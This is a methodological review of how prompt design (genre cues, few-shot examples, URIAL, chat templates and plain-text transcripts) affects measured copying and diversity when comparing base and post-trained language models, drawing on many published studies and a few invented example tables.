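Ziegler and colleagues used only one cue, so their results can't show how much the wording matters. They do suggest, indirectly, that the base model followed the customs of each genre. Human summaries began with the source's first three words about eight times as often for news as for Reddit posts, and the ratio was almost the same for the base model's summaries. The cue was identical for both genres, so the difference between the model's two rates must come from something else, such as the texts themselves or the lower temperature used for news.

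If genre customs affect copying, a cue from a different genre should change the copy rate. Many web pages repeat their own sentences in a box headed "Key points" or in a line under the headline, while people usually follow "TL;DR:" with a fresh sentence. A base model that has learned these patterns will probably copy more after "Key points:" than after "TL;DR:", and will probably copy least after "In other words,". These predictions are inferences, as no study seems to have compared cues in this way.

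A researcher can easily compare cues by running one base model on the same articles with four or five of them and reporting the density for each. If the base model's density ranges from 2 to 9 depending on the cue, and the post-trained model's is 6, the choice of cue determines which model appears to copy more. It would then be wrong to pick the cue after seeing the densities. It is better to choose it by the quality of the summaries it produces on a separate set of articles, and to publish the results for the other cues as well.

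When a base model is used to write essays, there is a risk that it will copy one from its training data. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the post that announced GPT-2, calls the model "chameleon-like" because it adapts to the style and content of the text it is given. A base model given the opening words of a famous document would probably continue that document. For example, a prompt headed "Politics and the English Language", with George Orwell's name under it, would probably lead the model to reproduce Orwell's essay, even if the researcher wanted a new one.

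Less famous openings can presumably have the same effect more weakly, by steering the model towards phrases that often follow them. Reynolds and McDonell recommend naming a well-known person as a compact way to specify a writing style. For a study of copying, though, an invented byline is safer, as is an opening published after the model's training data ended. The post-trained model should get the same opening, or the comparison will mix the effects of post-training and the prompt.

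OpenAI found that it took a few tries to get a good sample from GPT-2, and that about half were reasonable when the topic was very common in the training data, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus. Familiar topics therefore make a weak base model easier to use. But the model has probably also memorized the most text about those topics, so choosing them for quality may also select for copying.

### Letting both models continue human text

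A simpler design gives both models the first part of a human text to continue, with no cues. Reinhart, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs write like humans?*, did this with two collections of 12,000 texts, including news, fiction, academic articles and blogs. They gave each model a passage of about 500 words and compared its continuation with the author's next 500. The base versions of Llama 3, at 8 and 70 billion parameters, got only the passage. The post-trained versions also got an instruction to continue in the same style, tone and diction for exactly 500 words.

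The base models used most grammatical features at close to human rates, but the post-trained models in the study, including GPT-4o, used present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility") at two to five times the human rate. These measurements of style don't show whether the base or post-trained versions copied more.

These results may partly reflect copying. The fiction in one of the collections came from public-domain books on Project Gutenberg, which base models have very likely trained on. A base model that recites the next page of a novel will match the author's grammar perfectly. Fiction was only one of six text types in that collection, so recitation can't easily account for the whole result. Searching the continuations for sentences from the original texts would show how much it contributed.

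Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *AI Brown and AI Koditex*, used nearly the same method on 500 English texts and 676 Czech ones. Their models include the base and post-trained versions of Llama 3.1 405B, each at temperatures of 0 and 1. When the post-trained models got a passage with no instruction, they tended to analyze it, summarize it or answer questions about it. The researchers therefore added a short instruction to continue the text for at least 5,000 words, with a note that the result didn't need to be factually correct.

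The base model needed no such instruction, so the two prompts are not quite the same. Permission to be inaccurate might make a post-trained model less likely to repeat facts and phrases it has seen before, though this is speculation. The position of the instruction can also affect the output. In a part of the collection meant to imitate ChatGPT, Milička and colleagues first put the instruction to continue before the passage. They got many refusals and about half the intended amount of text, so they moved the instruction to the end.

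The outputs from this project are free to download, so a researcher could measure copying in a large matched pair without generating any new text. The human continuations would serve as a baseline, since human writers also repeat themselves. A passage about a bridge, for example, will keep using the bridge's name. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* handles the same problem for style by dividing each model's distance from the human text by the usual variation between two consecutive human passages. For copying, the researcher could measure how much of the human author's second passage repeats the first, and report how far each model exceeds that.

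Two studies of conversation made roughly this comparison, using a person's preceding words as the source. In *Instruction-Tuned Models Locally Produce More Syntactic Overlap* (2026), both base and tuned models wrote replies that were closer to the preceding text than people's replies were. The base model's replies were closer in wording than the tuned model's in three of the five matched pairs (0.061 above the human level against 0.046 for Llama 3.1 70B), and the tuned model's were closer in the other two. The tuned model's replies were closer in meaning in all five. Tuned models may therefore stick more closely to what a person has said without repeating more of the words.

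Names may be an exception. *Do language models accommodate their users?* (2025) found that base models repeated proper nouns from the previous turn about as often as people did, while tuned models repeated them significantly more. A copy rate that includes names could make a post-trained model look more prone to copying than it is. Neither study measured long runs of identical words, and replying in a conversation is a very different task from writing a report.

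When the output is short and has a recognizable form, a plain request can be enough. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model and several post-trained versions for four-line poems on everyday topics. The base model received the request without examples or chat markers. According to the appendix, the wording of its request could differ slightly, because base models often need a request placed in a context rather than phrased as a direct command. The paper doesn't print the poem prompt, so it is hard to tell how closely it resembled a document to be continued. West and Potts kept sampling until they had 20 poems of the right length.

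Readers then compared poems by the base model and two post-trained versions. On all four topics, they ranked the base model's poem as most original. The readers were judging how original a poem seemed, and they could not have recognized a copied line they had never read, so their rankings are weak evidence that base models copy less. The winning poem about sleep begins "Sweet sleep, how soothing is thy receding power", which sounds much like nineteenth-century verse. Only a search of the training data could show whether the poem is entirely new.

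## Few-shot templates and what the examples teach

A cue such as "TL;DR:" doesn't specify how long or formal a summary should be, or how closely it should follow the article. A few-shot template makes much of this clear by placing finished examples of the task before the new case. Because the examples repeat the same pattern, the most likely continuation after the new article is another instance of it. Researchers call each example a shot, and a prompt with no examples zero-shot.

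The examples usually improve a base model's writing. But they can also change the copy rate, because they add text that the model can copy and show how closely an answer should follow its source.

### Building the template

This template asks for a short report on the invented Hallam Road pool:

```
Three briefing reports, each written from the source notes
printed above it.

=== REPORT 1 OF 3 ===
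SOURCE NOTES
Note A. Library visits fell from 61,000 to 44,000 a year
after Monday opening ended.
Note B. Reopening on Mondays would cost $38,000 a year.

REPORT
The library has lost more than a quarter of its visitors
since it stopped opening on Mondays. Winning them back would
cost just over $2 a visit, and only if all of them return.
END OF REPORT

=== REPORT 2 OF 3 ===
SOURCE NOTES
Note A. In the winter trial, 412 streetlights were off from
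midnight to 5 a.m. Their electricity use fell by 31 percent.
Note B. Police recorded 18 thefts on these streets, against
19 the winter before.

REPORT
Darker streets saved nearly a third of the power, with no
sign of more crime. One winter is too short to rule it out.
END OF REPORT

=== REPORT 3 OF 3 ===
SOURCE NOTES
[the notes on the Hallam Road pool]

REPORT
```

The numbering shows that the third report is the last, which makes the model less likely to add a fourth. The fixed labels separate the notes from the report, and "END OF REPORT" marks where the software should cut the output. The examples are about a library and streetlights, which are far enough from swimming that any phrase copied from them would look out of place.

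Examples also teach things that nobody intended. Both reports here are two sentences long and end with a caution, so the model will probably do the same. If the study needs a thousand-word report, the examples have to be about that long.

Long examples use up context, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Suppose each set of notes takes 2,000 tokens and each report 1,300 (about 1,000 words). Two examples then use 6,600 tokens, and the new notes and report bring the total to 9,900. With five examples, the total is 19,800.

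*HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens, puts two examples in most prompts, partly so that it can test base models. In the summarization prompts, a short placeholder phrase replaces each example's document to save space. Base and post-trained models both did better with the examples. However, the placeholder is a drawback for studying copying, because the prompt doesn't show whether the example summaries reuse their sources' words.

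Another way to save space is to shorten the sources. In *Abstracts or full text?* (2026), two models of about a billion parameters wrote plain-language summaries of biomedical papers. The summaries scored higher when the prompts used abstracts instead of full texts, and highest with three examples that used abstracts. These scores don't measure copying, and a model that sees only the abstract has much less text to copy from.

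A researcher can use the same examples for every query or retrieve the ones most similar to each query from a large collection. Lin and colleagues tried both with the base model Llama-2-7B and had GPT models score the answers from 1 to 5. The average was 3.18 with ordinary fixed examples and 3.72 with examples retrieved from about 800,000 question-and-answer pairs. Fixed examples in a carefully chosen style did better than either, at 4.33.

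Retrieving examples for each task is riskier in a study of copying, because an example on the same subject may contain sentences that the model could copy into its answer. *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2024) found a related problem in classification tasks, where models often gave the new case the same label as the retrieved examples. Fixed examples avoid this problem, but every output then depends on the same few texts. Using several fixed sets, and changing the order of the examples within each, shows whether a result depends on a particular set or order.

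### Five examples for a news summary

Zhang and colleagues tested how much examples help ten models write summaries. The six base models were GPT-3 in three sizes, Meta's OPT, Tsinghua University's GLM and a model from Cohere. The four instruction-tuned models were three of OpenAI's Instruct models and one from Anthropic. Each model summarized 100 articles from CNN/Daily Mail and 100 from XSum, a set of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries.

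For CNN/Daily Mail, the prompt was "Article: [article]. Summarize the article in three sentences. Summary:", and the XSum prompt asked for one sentence instead. The temperature was 0.3 throughout. All ten models were given five examples, and the six OpenAI models were also tested without any. To fit the examples into the context, the researchers chose articles of 50 to 150 tokens.

Three paid annotators judged whether each summary was faithful to the article and rated its coherence from 1 to 5. In each cell, the first figure is the share of summaries judged faithful and the second is the coherence rating.

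| Model and dataset | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B, CNN/Daily Mail | 0.76 / 2.65 | 0.99 / 3.95 |
| Instruct Davinci, CNN/Daily Mail | 0.99 / 4.15 | 0.98 / 4.13 |
| GPT-3 175B, XSum | 0.80 / 2.78 | 0.69 / 4.69 |
| Instruct Davinci, XSum | 0.97 / 4.41 | 0.77 / 4.83 |

On CNN/Daily Mail, the examples brought the largest base model close to its post-trained counterpart. They helped the smallest GPT-3 model even more, raising its faithfulness from 0.29 to 0.86. Without examples, GPT-3 175B often did not follow the instruction. In one case, it summarized an article about a handbag and then added a question about the article's main idea.

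On XSum, the examples made both models more coherent but less faithful. The likely cause is the example summaries, which came from the dataset and were judged faithful by annotators only 37% of the time. XSum uses the bold text at the top of a BBC article as the summary and removes it from the article, so the summary can contain facts missing from the rest of the article. Five such examples would probably lead a model to add facts of its own. Invented facts would also lower the copy rate, even if the model paraphrased no better.

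The rise in faithfulness on CNN/Daily Mail is also hard to interpret, because a model can be faithful simply by copying. The short example articles may have encouraged copying, since a three-sentence summary of a 100-token article repeats much of its content. The paper doesn't report coverage or density for the base models, so it is unclear how much they copied.

Instruct Davinci's summaries had a much higher density than the freelance writers'. The researchers also checked ten pairs of summaries by hand and found that the model sometimes copied a whole sentence, while the writers never did. Examples can't have caused this copying, because the model's prompt contained none. Newer models still seem to copy more than people. In *Not too long do read* (2025), researchers' very short summaries of scientific abstracts had a larger share of new n-grams than those of any model tested, including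 Llama 4 and gpt-oss.

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) measured coverage and density for base and post-trained models that had all seen a few examples. It found few consistent trends in how copying related to the quality of the summaries. Differences in summary length may be part of the reason, because they make densities hard to compare. On XSum, articles were only 1.65 times as long as the summaries by OpenAI's smallest model, but at least 6 times as long as those by every other model.

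### The URIAL prompt

The best-known few-shot template for base models is URIAL, short for "Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment". Lin and colleagues designed it to make a base model behave like an assistant. The prompt begins with a system text describing a conversation with a helpful, polite and honest assistant. Three example questions and answers follow, on subjects such as renewable energy. Each answer opens warmly, usually gives numbered points, and ends with a short summary. The prompt is 1,011 tokens long with three examples, 543 with one, and 2,026 with eight.

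With URIAL, the base model Mistral-7B scored 4.63 out of 5 on Lin and colleagues' own test, against 4.44 for its official post-trained version. Llama-2-70B also scored higher than its post-trained version, at 4.74 against 4.67, but Llama-2-7B scored lower, at 4.33 against 4.47. Replacing the three examples with three others hardly changed Mistral's score.

*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) checked these results on more models. It used MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 scores the answers to a question and a follow-up from 1 to 10.

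| Model | First turn: URIAL / official | Second turn: URIAL / official |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 / 7.37 | 6.61 / 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 / 7.31 | 5.86 / 6.39 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.2 | 6.99 / 8.06 | 5.55 / 7.21 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 / 8.96 | 5.09 / 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 / 8.96 | 5.04 / 9.03 |

URIAL was competitive on first turns, but it beat the official version for only two models, Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1. It did worse on the second turn for every model, perhaps because its examples contain no follow-up questions. A summary or report needs only one turn, so the first-turn scores matter more here. URIAL's sampling settings, which include a repetition penalty, also improved the base models' answers, even without the examples.

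Zhao and colleagues then took the prompt apart, and found that the system text made little difference while the examples did. For Mistral-7B-v0.2, these were the first-turn scores:

| What the prompt contained | Score |
|---|---|
| No examples | 6.52 |
| Questions without answers | 5.90 |
| Answers without questions | 6.94 |
| Questions with answers to a different kind of question | 4.13 |
| Questions with the correct answers | 6.99 |

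The model seems to learn mainly from the answers in the examples, which may also be why placeholder documents work in HELMET. But a mismatched answer is worse than no example, so a researcher who wants essays should use essays as the example answers. Adding more good examples raised first-turn scores, which leveled off after 10 to 30 examples.

URIAL works well for getting answers from a base model but poorly for studying what post-training does to writing. Lin and colleagues modeled its example answers on the style of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so a base model that follows them imitates post-trained writing. If that style involves more or less copying than ordinary human prose, the base model will pick up some of the difference, and the effect of post-training will seem smaller than it is. Using human-written examples of the genre under study avoids this problem.

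### Extractive examples and extractive answers

If the example summaries in a prompt copy whole sentences from their articles, the model's summaries will probably do the same. The available evidence for this is indirect, since no study seems to have varied how extractive the examples are and measured the density of the output.

Long and colleagues gave four post-trained models five examples each, with the example summaries rewritten in the active voice, the passive voice or more formal language. They measured how many words the models' summaries shared with the original human ones. On SAMSum, a set of chat conversations with summaries, a version of GPT-3.5 scored 32.29 with the original examples and 27.57 with the formal ones. Long and colleagues conclude that the models imitated the examples' style without being told to. The lower scores fit that conclusion, but the formal examples could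 also have made the summaries worse.

Training on examples gives similar evidence. *SCURank* (2026) trained small summarizers on summaries written by larger models. Those trained on summaries from a varied group of large models had lower coverage and density than those trained on the baseline set. The paper suggests that varied phrasing in the training summaries caused this. Examples in a prompt could have a weaker or shorter-lived effect, since they don't change the model's weights.

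The XSum result is closer to the case of copying, because the examples changed how the summaries related to the articles, not only their style. If examples with unsupported facts lead a model to add such facts, examples with copied sentences could plausibly lead it to copy from the article.

### Text that leaks from the examples

A model can also copy from the examples. Gupta and Ishihara (2026) measured this in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*. They showed six post-trained models three product reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in all, and asked each model to review a different kind of product in that person's style, in 600 to 900 words. The study covered 100 reviewers with two sets of examples each, so every model wrote 200 reviews for each version of the prompt.

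The table gives the number of sentences that exactly matched one in the examples. The longer prompt added advice on style and a strong instruction not to copy.

| Model | Simple prompt | Longer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 743 | 690 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 38 | 2 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 34 | 47 |
| GPT 5.2 Pro | 13 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11 | 17 |
| GPT 5.2 | 2 | 3 |

People also repeat themselves. Gupta and Ishihara compared three reviews by each person with three others by the same person and found 58 exact matches. Only Gemini 3 Pro exceeded that number, with three to four copied sentences per review. The instruction not to copy barely affected Gemini, but the number of matches fell sharply for Grok and GPT 5.2 Pro. Because the longer prompt also changed the advice on style, the instruction may not explain the whole drop.

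Exact matching missed some of the copying. One example review contained the sentence "Convincing fitbit to implement it is the hard part", and a generated review repeated it with "the developers" in place of "fitbit".

The copying also made Gemini look like the best imitator. On an automatic measure of writing style, 32.5% of its reviews passed as the work of the person it was imitating, compared with at most 2.5% for any other model. A researcher who chooses a template by how closely the outputs resemble the examples could therefore pick the one that leads to the most copying.

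These figures probably overstate leakage from an ordinary template, since the task was to imitate the examples. The study included no base models, which might leak more because they have little besides the examples to show them the task. But *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (2024) found that instruction-tuned models were more prone than base models to a looser kind of leakage, in which an irrelevant detail in the prompt affects what a model writes about. This may be because the base models' answers were more generic. Base and post-trained models given the same examples may therefore leak to different degrees.

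A word count can also miss loose leakage. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), models wrote stories, essays and jokes with a secret in the prompt, and a reader model tried to pick the secret out of two options. The reader was right 72% of the time with long jokes by Sonnet, but no better than chance (50%) with short ones. Every model leaked more when the secret was in the user's message than in the system prompt, so the position of the examples could matter too.

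Longer templates might increase copying of every kind. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) measured how much of seven models' step-by-step reasoning repeated the prompt. As the prompt grew from about 8,000 to 64,000 tokens, the share of three-word runs in the reasoning that also appeared in the prompt rose from 41.5% to 70.8% for Qwen-3.5-Plus, and from 20.0% to 29.7% for Claude. Some of that rise is due to chance, because a longer prompt contains more three-word runs to match. Reasoning also has to restate facts in a way that an essay doesn't, so the result gives some reason to keep templates short but doesn't show that long ones increase copying in essays.

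### Swapping the examples

A researcher can measure the effect of extractive examples by writing two summaries for each example article. The extractive one joins sentences from the article, and the abstractive one gives the same facts in new words. Both should be accurate and about equally long, so that they differ only in how much they copy. The base model and the post-trained model then summarize the same new articles with each set. In this invented result, the figures are densities:

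| Examples in the prompt | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| Abstractive | 2.5 | 6.0 |

The researcher would conclude that post-training slightly reduces copying if the prompts used only the extractive examples, but that it more than doubles copying if they used only the abstractive ones. The complete table shows that the answer depends on the examples, which affect the base model more than the post-trained one. Real models may well differ in this way, since Yen and colleagues suggest that heavy instruction tuning can make models worse at learning from examples.

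The post-trained model needs the same examples as the base model, even though it can do the task without them. It should also do the task once with no examples, because the examples may change how it writes, as they did for Instruct Davinci on XSum.

Leakage requires a separate check, with two sets of examples on unrelated subjects. Half of the runs use set A and half use set B, and the researcher compares every output with both:

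leakage = (overlap with the examples shown) − (overlap with the examples not shown)

Overlap here means the share of the output's words that are in runs of five or more words also found in the examples. Runs that also occur in the article don't count. If 3% of the words match the examples shown and 1% match examples that weren't shown, about 2% of the text probably leaked from the examples shown. Subtracting the 1% corrects for phrases that any writer might use.

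## Chat templates on base models, plain prompts on post-trained ones

Chat software wraps each request to a post-trained model in a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers and labels that separates the turns of a conversation. A base model usually gets a document without a template. A study that compares the two in their usual settings therefore changes both the model and the prompt, and either could cause a difference in copying.

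### What a template adds

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that every stage of post-training relies on this format. For open models, the template is a short program stored with the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. There are many versions, and one common design derives from ChatML, OpenAI's early attempt at a standard.

The table shows how the Qwen2.5 template formats a request, based on the excerpt in *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (2024).

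| Order | What the model receives | Kind of text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A marker that opens a turn | Special token |
| 2 | The word "system" and a line break | Ordinary text |
| 3 | "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." | Ordinary text |
| 4 | A marker that closes the turn | Special token |
| 5 | A marker that opens a turn | Special token |
| 6 | The word "user" and a line break | Ordinary text |
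| 7 | The article and the request for a summary | The researcher's text |
| 8 | A marker that closes the turn | Special token |
| 9 | A marker that opens a turn | Special token |
| 10 | The word "assistant" and a line break | Ordinary text |

The model's answer comes next. It should end with another closing marker, which tells the software to stop.

The text in the third row is easy to overlook because the template inserts it when the researcher supplies no system prompt. The Llama 3.1 template inserts a knowledge cutoff of December 2023 and a current date of July 26, 2024. The Qwen3 template can add an empty block where the model's reasoning would otherwise go.

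A system prompt can affect how much a model copies. Aerni and colleagues more than halved the Llama 3.1 models' overlap with web text by using a system prompt that asked for original writing. The default system texts contain no such request, but a current date of July 2024 could still confuse a model that has to write a council report dated January 2025. It is safest to print the exact input before a study begins, and to give both models the same system text or none.

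### What the markers mean to a base model

A language model represents each token as an embedding, a list of numbers adjusted during training. If a marker never occurs in the pretraining data, the model can't learn what it stands for. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) says that the developers gave the chat markers random embeddings before pretraining and left them unchanged until midtraining. Before that point, a chat template would have put random numbers where the prompt needed to show its structure. The mismatch between these embeddings and ordinary ones also made midtraining unstable in the larger of the two models.

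Other base models have learned the markers. Qwen trained Qwen3.5-9B-Base on them so that users could fine-tune it efficiently with the official template. A base model like this may well answer a request in the chat template, but its answer will partly reflect that training.

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues tested whether to include the markers in midtraining by doing short training runs on the same instruction data with and without them. The model trained with the markers kept printing them in its answers, and it scored 0 on GSM8K, compared with 49.43 for the model trained without them. The score fell to 0 mainly because the scoring software could no longer find the answers. With a chat template written in ordinary text, the score fell only to 46.02.

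The developers then removed the markers and the template from the instruction data and separated its parts with line breaks. A request followed by line breaks is therefore probably closer to the Olmo 3 base model's training data than any chat template is.

The tokenizers need checking too. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the base and post-trained versions of OLMo 2 were mistakenly released with tokenizers that split text differently. The developers retrained the post-trained models to fix this. Running every prompt through both tokenizers and comparing the results takes a few minutes and would catch such a mismatch.

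### The plain-text transcript

A plain-text transcript formats the prompt as a conversation without special tokens. It puts "User:" before the request and "Assistant:" where the answer should begin, often after a sentence saying that the text is a conversation with a helpful assistant. Base models are trained on interviews, plays and chat logs, so they can often follow this layout. It is also the official format for some post-trained models. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) lists it as the template for DeepSeek-7B-Chat. Researchers can therefore give the base and chat versions of that model the same input without using an unfamiliar marker.

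Thomas (2025), in *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 24*, gave several base models a transcript in which a user asks for a synonym for "bright". The smallest GPT-2 model printed a series of empty turns, and the largest printed turns filled with question marks. The much newer Qwen3-0.6B-Base gave a passable answer, then wrote the user's question again and repeated its own answer word for word. Software for a study of summaries would have to cut the output at the next "User:" label, or the same summary could count twice.

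A transcript can also make a capable base model fail to answer a question. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave six base models 500 mathematics problems and had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each output answered the question or just continued the text. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time when given only the question, and less often with a transcript. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with a transcript than with the bare question.

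Liu and colleagues then scored two Qwen2.5-Math base models on five mathematics tests. These are the average scores:

| Prompt | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Bare question | 33.1 | 38.2 |
| Qwen chat template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| Four worked examples | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| Plain-text transcript | 7.9 | 0.0 |

The larger model clearly can do mathematics, so it scored zero because the transcript didn't suit it. The transcript also asked for the reasoning and the answer in separate tags, which may have contributed to the low score. Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen pretrained these models on questions joined directly to their answers, which would explain why the bare question worked best. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) likewise attributes the Qwen2.5 base models' ability to follow instructions to synthetic pretraining data.

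The prompt also changed how much post-training seemed to improve the score. With suitable practice questions, reinforcement learning brought the smaller model to about 40 with all three prompts, a gain of about 32 points with the transcript, 16 with the chat template and 7 with the bare question. A base model's copy rate could depend on the prompt just as much, which would change the apparent effect of post-training on copying.

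Even when a transcript works, it may lead the base model to write like an assistant. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, had three base models write metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope, with 100 samples for each topic. For time, the plainest prompt was "Here is a metaphor about time: time is". Another version added "Sure! Happy to help." before this text.

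With the plain prompt, the Llama 3.1 base model compared time to things as varied as a rubber band and a worm. With the cheerful, assistant-style opening, 87% of its metaphors compared time to a river, while 85% of Olmo 3's and 76% of Qwen3's compared it to a thief. Across the five topics, all three models gave their most uniform answers with that opening. These were short metaphors rather than reports, but four words in an assistant's style were enough to make a base model's choices resemble those of a post-trained one. A transcript that describes a helpful assistant could have the same effect, which would hide some of the difference between base and post-trained models that a study is trying to measure.

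### Crossing the models with the prompts

A researcher can separate the effect of the model's weights from the effect of the prompt by running each model with each form of prompt. The article, the requested length and any other instructions should stay the same. If the prompt supplies the answer's opening words, they should come after the marker or label that begins the answer. In the user's turn, they would be source text, and the model might start by repeating them.

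In this invented result, the figures are densities:

| | Continuation | Transcript | Chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.0 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| Post-trained model | 4.0 | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Difference | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 |

A study that used only each model's usual prompt would compare 3.0 with 8.0 and report a gap of 5.0. The full table allows that gap to be split in two ways:

5.0 = 1.0 (new weights, continuation prompt) + 4.0 (chat template, post-trained model)

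5.0 = 1.5 (chat template, base model) + 3.5 (new weights, chat template)

The new weights account for 20% of the gap in the first calculation and 70% in the second. Both figures are correct, but they differ because the template raises density by 4.0 in the post-trained model and only 1.5 in the base model. The extra 2.5 appears only when the new weights and the template are used together.

The template triggers the extra copying behind that 2.5, but the copying is still a result of post-training, which taught the model to respond to the template this way. A study should report both columns, because the chat-template column matters most for estimating how much a chat product copies, while the continuation column matters most for finding out whether post-training changed how the model continues any document.

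Some combinations of model and prompt format will give less reliable results than others. If the base model was never trained on the chat template's markers, its result with the template may reflect the unfamiliar format. The transcript is then the better format for comparing the two models, provided both write summaries when given it. Post-trained models can also fail on continuation prompts. Milička and colleagues found that they often analyzed a passage when the prompt didn't tell them to continue it.

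### Story writing with and without a template

Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, ran three of the four cells in the basic version of this design. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of five models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3, OLMo 7B and OLMo 2 7B. The models wrote stories from 53 prompts on a Reddit forum, each of which had at least 50 stories by people.

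The completion prompt contained the writing prompt, the words "The story is as follows:" and the first 20 tokens of a human story. The chat version replaced the quoted words with "Write a story" and applied the model's own template. The base models got only the completion prompt, while the tuned models got both. For each writing prompt, every combination of model and prompt form produced 50 stories, each from a different opening. Sampling used a temperature of 1, a top-p of 0.95 and a limit of 500 tokens per story.

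One of the main measures was the Vendi score, which estimates how many different texts a set really contains:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities between all pairs of texts, divided by the number of texts. For 50 stories, the score ranges from 1 if they are identical to 50 if they have nothing in common. Peeperkorn and colleagues calculated it once from shared n-grams and once from similarity of meaning.

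The tuned models' stories were less diverse than the base models' even with the completion prompt, so the template can't explain the whole difference. Diversity fell further with the chat template, except on the n-gram score for Llama 3.1. After tuning, the stories also resembled human ones more closely but covered less of the range of human stories.

Peeperkorn and colleagues also tested the two OLMo models at checkpoints between the tuning stages. Supervised fine-tuning reduced diversity, DPO reduced it most, and the final reinforcement learning stage had little effect. Fortier and colleagues reached a different conclusion with Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. On 100 open-ended questions, the answers were already very similar after supervised fine-tuning, and the later stages made them only slightly more similar.

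The choice of questions may explain some of the disagreement. Fortier and colleagues used questions already known to produce similar answers, so DPO had less room to make the answers more similar. They also left base models out of that comparison, so it can't show how much similarity supervised fine-tuning added.

None of this shows which models copy more. Diversity measures how much a model's outputs differ from one another, while a copy rate measures how much of each output matches a source or a corpus. If a base model recited 50 different Reddit stories from its training data, the set would be highly diverse even though every word was copied. A tuned model could write 50 nearly identical stories without copying a sentence. Recitation is a real possibility here, because each prompt contained the first words of a human story, and Peeperkorn and colleagues note that those stories could easily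 be in the models' training data.

### Which part of the template narrows the output

In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) gave each of five tuned models the same nine tasks, including answering questions, completing stories and recommending books, both in the full chat template and as a bare instruction. Diversity was higher with the bare instruction in 41 of the 45 comparisons. On one set of story prompts, the average distance in meaning between Llama-3-8B-Instruct's outputs was 0.42 with the bare instruction and 0.33 with the template. Raising the temperature increased diversity in both formats, but by less with the template.

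To find out why the chat template lowered diversity, Yun and colleagues tested altered versions of it. One replaced the markers with meaningless ones, and another kept only role labels in ordinary text, much like a transcript. Both produced somewhat more diverse output than the full template, but less diverse output than the bare instruction. Role labels alone seem to bring back part of a post-trained model's chat behavior, so a transcript is not a neutral prompt for such a model.

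Removing the template from a model that expects it can hurt its performance. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the usual chat format, and it scored 39% on GSM8K with the template and 24% without it. A second model, which they fine-tuned on instructions without any chat format, scored 44% without a template. The lower score therefore came from the mismatch between training and prompt, not from the plain prompt itself. In a study of copying, a post-trained model given a continuation prompt may likewise write worse summaries than it could with its template, so its copy rate needs to be read alongside the quality of its summaries.

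Using or omitting a chat template can reverse a finding. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) reported that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended requests. *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026) repeated one of its tests, asking 14 models to "Write a metaphor about time" 50 times each. With chat templates, most answers compared time to a river or a weaver. Without them, the models also compared time to a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow, and their answers no longer converged.

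That reversal comes from a plot of answers to a single request, so it is a good reason to test templates but weak evidence of how large their effect is. Without a template, some models may also have continued the request instead of answering it, which would itself scatter the points. The original finding has problems too, because answers can get high similarity scores without expressing the same idea. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Their median similarity was still about 0.7, because they shared a subject, a language and a form.

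Similarity of meaning is also a poor substitute for shared wording, because models that converge on the same ideas can still word them quite differently. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) scored how similar different models' answers are, on a scale where values near 1 mean about as similar as two answers from the same model. The score was 0.905 for meaning but only 0.341 for BLEU, which counts shared word sequences.

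### What templates may do to copy rates

The template studies above measured diversity, similarity and accuracy. None reports how often models copy from a source or a training corpus, so the effect of templates on copying has to be inferred.

The chat template probably strengthens whatever post-training taught about copying from the source. It should raise the copy rate if training rewarded summaries that stayed close to the article's wording, and lower it if training rewarded paraphrase. A plain prompt can also trigger a habit from post-training if it resembles the training format. Ziegler and colleagues' model, for example, copied whole sentences after the cue "TL;DR:" because reinforcement learning had used that cue.

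Removing the template may make a post-trained model recite more of its training data, since it then behaves more like a base model. Kwon and Zou gave 16 post-trained models very short openings such as "Actually," without a template. One DeepSeek output contained a mathematics question and its solution in the file format of ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT. The model may have memorized the passage or invented it. Finding out which would require searching the training data.

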